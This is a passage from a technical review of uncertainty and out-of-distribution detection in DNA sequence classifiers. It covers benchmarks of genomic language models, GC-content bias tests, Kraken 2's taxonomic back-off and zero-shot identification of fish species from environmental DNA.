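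Withheld bacteria were the hardest group for the epinet, as near-OOD inputs usually are. The epinet's 64.3% is close to the 64.0% of a plain convolutional network with MSP on the 2019 benchmark, although the two tests used different bacteria. Freezing the transformer may have limited both methods. The 2021 DNA transformer also did poorly before fine-tuning.

Hearne and Rosen measured calibration error as the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The epinet's error was close to zero on the metagenomic reads, even though detection of new bacteria was weak. On a second task, classifying genes without a change of data, dropout had the lower error, at 0.008 compared with 0.028. The square roots of these errors give typical gaps of about 9 and 17 percentage points.

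Dropout sometimes detects OOD inputs better than other methods. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) tested a model trained on human sequences, with viral sequences as the OOD inputs. Dropout had the highest AUROC, at 89%, followed by a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for its weights, at 87%, and an ensemble at 84%. The Bayesian network's uncertainty was the highest on viral sequences, but dropout more reliably gave viral sequences higher uncertainty than human ones. Detection depends on this ranking, which a large rise in uncertainty does not guarantee.

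The same results show that AUROC can overstate how well a method detects unfamiliar sequences. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of human sequences, dropout detected only 40% of the viral ones and the ensemble 26%, even though human and viral DNA differ far more than the DNA of two related genera.

### GC-content and false alarms in the newer models

*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tests whether newer models still rely on GC-content, as the 2019 generative model did. In its benchmark, models must distinguish bacterial DNA from the DNA of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Many phages insert their genome into a bacterium's chromosome, where it is called a prophage. Both classes are labeled, so this is not an OOD test, but it measures whether the models' embeddings contain information beyond simple composition.

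The benchmark scores predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four counts of right and wrong answers:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Lindsey and colleagues first trained small classifiers on frozen embeddings, and repeated this with copies of the models that had random weights. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. At a length of 8,000 letters, pre-training raised the MCC from 0.42 to 0.98 for GENERanno, from 0.58 to 0.95 for the Nucleotide Transformer and from 0.26 to 0.91 for megaDNA. The gain comes from pre-training, because the architecture is the same. The 2021 DNA study did not include a comparison with random weights.

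To test for GC bias, Lindsey and colleagues shuffled the letters of every sequence. Shuffling preserves the GC-content exactly but destroys any genes or patterns, so a model that does not use GC-content should have an MCC of 0. The MCCs ranged from 0 to 0.13, with the highest values for DNABERT-2 and the Nucleotide Transformer. They conclude that GC-content explains only a small part of the models' performance.

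The conclusion is plausible, but the test has limits. Shuffled sequences are unlike anything the classifier trained on. If a model classifies nearly all of them as bacterial, its MCC will be close to 0 even if it uses GC-content to classify real DNA. Shuffling also destroys a subtler kind of composition, the frequencies of short strings such as GATC, so a model could rely heavily on those and still pass the test.

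False alarm rates differed far more between models. On purely bacterial sequences, GENERanno wrongly reported a phage 2.3% of the time and Caduceus 57.1%. They missed 2.4% and 11.6% of phages, respectively. If 5% of a genome's segments came from prophages, about 69% of GENERanno's alarms would be correct, but only 8% of Caduceus's. Caduceus was trained only on human DNA, which fits the researchers' conclusion that relevant training data matter more than size.

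When Lindsey and colleagues scanned 80 whole bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages, false positive rates were two to ten times higher than on selected segments. After they smoothed the scores along each genome and removed weak candidates, Evo 2 had the highest MCC of the genomic language models, 0.680. ProkBERT-mini, which has only 110 million parameters and was trained on carefully selected genomes of bacteria and archaea, reached 0.658. The best traditional tool, geNomad, scored 0.11 higher than Evo 2.

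At least two models flagged each of 305 regions outside the verified prophages. The researchers examined these by hand and judged 22 to be likely phages and 92 to be possible ones. The other 191 were mostly weak phage signals or other mobile DNA, which moves between bacteria and resembles prophages in composition and structure. The false alarms are somewhat like near-OOD errors, because a two-label classifier had to label sequences that resemble one class without clearly belonging to it.

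### Naming a family instead of a genus

Organisms belong to nested groups, so a classifier that cannot identify a read's genus may still identify its family or order. Established tools such as Kraken 2 already do this. Kraken 2 cuts a read into overlapping strings, by default 35 letters long, and looks each one up in a database of known genomes. It assigns a string found in only one genus to that genus, and a string found in several genera to the smallest group that contains them all. It then picks the most specific label with the best support and checks whether a large enough share of the read's strings falls within that group. If not, it moves up one rank and checks again. If even the highest rank fails, the read stays unclassified.

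A 250-letter read has 216 such strings. Suppose 20 of them map to Escherichia, 30 to its family and 10 to bacteria in general, while the other 156 match nothing.

| Label | Strings within the group | Share of all strings |
|---|---|---|
| Escherichia | 20 | 9% |
| Its family, the Enterobacteriaceae | 50 | 23% |
| Bacteria | 60 | 28% |

With no minimum share, Kraken 2 would classify the read as "Escherichia". At a minimum of 20% it would assign the read only to the family, and at 30% it would leave it unclassified. Distant relatives often go unclassified because a single changed letter can alter 35 strings.

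*DeepMicrobes*, a neural classifier for short reads, is more accurate than Kraken and Kraken 2 according to *Artificial Intelligence for Microbiology and Microbiome Research* (2024), but adding a species means retraining the whole network. The same review reports that BERTax, which uses masked pre-training followed by fine-tuning, classifies new species significantly better than any earlier method. A new species has no label of its own, but it can belong to a group that the classifier knows.

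A classifier with probabilities can back off by adding them up. Karr, Hauzel and colleagues (2021), in *Specified Certainty Classification, with Application to Read Classification for Reference-Guided Metagenomic Assembly*, let a classifier give a less precise answer whenever it needs to in order to reach a chosen level of certainty. Applied to taxonomy, the probability of a group $g$ is

$$P(g \mid x) = \sum_{c \in g} p(y=c \mid x)$$

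and the system reports the smallest group that reaches the required level. If a read gets 52% for Escherichia, 41% for Salmonella and 4% for Yersinia, a laboratory that requires 90% would get the family of the first two. One that requires 95% would get the order that contains all three.

This would work well for Lelliottia reads, because a read that resembles both Escherichia and Salmonella would be assigned to the family that all three share, which is more useful than a rejection. Dietzia would remain a problem, because the 2019 classifiers were often confident about its reads. The probabilities of the known genera add up to one, so the chosen level of certainty holds only if the read comes from a known genus.

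Backing off also changes which reads count as OOD. Hearne and Rosen (2026) built a dataset around this point, *PBsim Taxanomic Classification ID/OOD benchmark dataset*. They used 4,634 genomes, one per genus, to simulate reads of about 6,000 letters, 24 times as long as those in the 2019 benchmark. One test set contains new genera from families in the training data, so its reads are OOD for a genus classifier but in-distribution for a family classifier. Another contains new families from known orders, and a third contains non-bacterial organisms that share no lineage with the training data. Researchers can use these test sets to measure detection at several taxonomic distances from the training data.

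In *Zero-shot deep learning for the annotation of unknown eDNA sequences*, Stalder, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) tried to name species for which they had no DNA sequence. They studied marine fish using environmental DNA, the traces of DNA that organisms leave in water or soil. Their reference database had sequences from 7,445 species, but their evolutionary tree gave positions for 31,516, including species without a sequence.

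The first step gives each species $i$ a vector $e_i$ of 64 numbers, so that distances between vectors match distances on the tree:

$$L_i = \sum_{j \in S_i} \bigl(d_{\text{tree}}(i,j) - d_{\cos}(e_i,e_j)\bigr)^2, \qquad d_{\cos}(e_i,e_j) = 1 - \frac{e_i^{\top}e_j}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_j\rVert}$$

The set $S_i$ contains one randomly chosen species from the other side of each branching point on the way to species $i$, so it includes both close and distant relatives. In the second step, a network learns to map DNA sequences into the same space. A sequence from a species without a reference should land near that species' relatives, and the system converts the sequence's position into a probability for each species. Another network adjusts these probabilities using data on which species live together.

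For species without a reference sequence, the full method identified the correct species in about 24% of cases, from more than 31,000 possibilities. A system that rejected all these sequences would have missed those correct identifications. Geographic information can help distinguish close relatives whose short marker sequences are nearly the same.

All the "unseen" fish were already on the tree, so the method fills gaps in a reference database. An undiscovered species has no position on the tree, although the method might still place its sequence near the right family. The method also needs a rule for choosing which rank to report, because species probabilities alone do not show whether the true species is among those listed. For bacteria, the tree would be much less complete than for fish, and organisms that nobody has identified would have no co-occurrence records.
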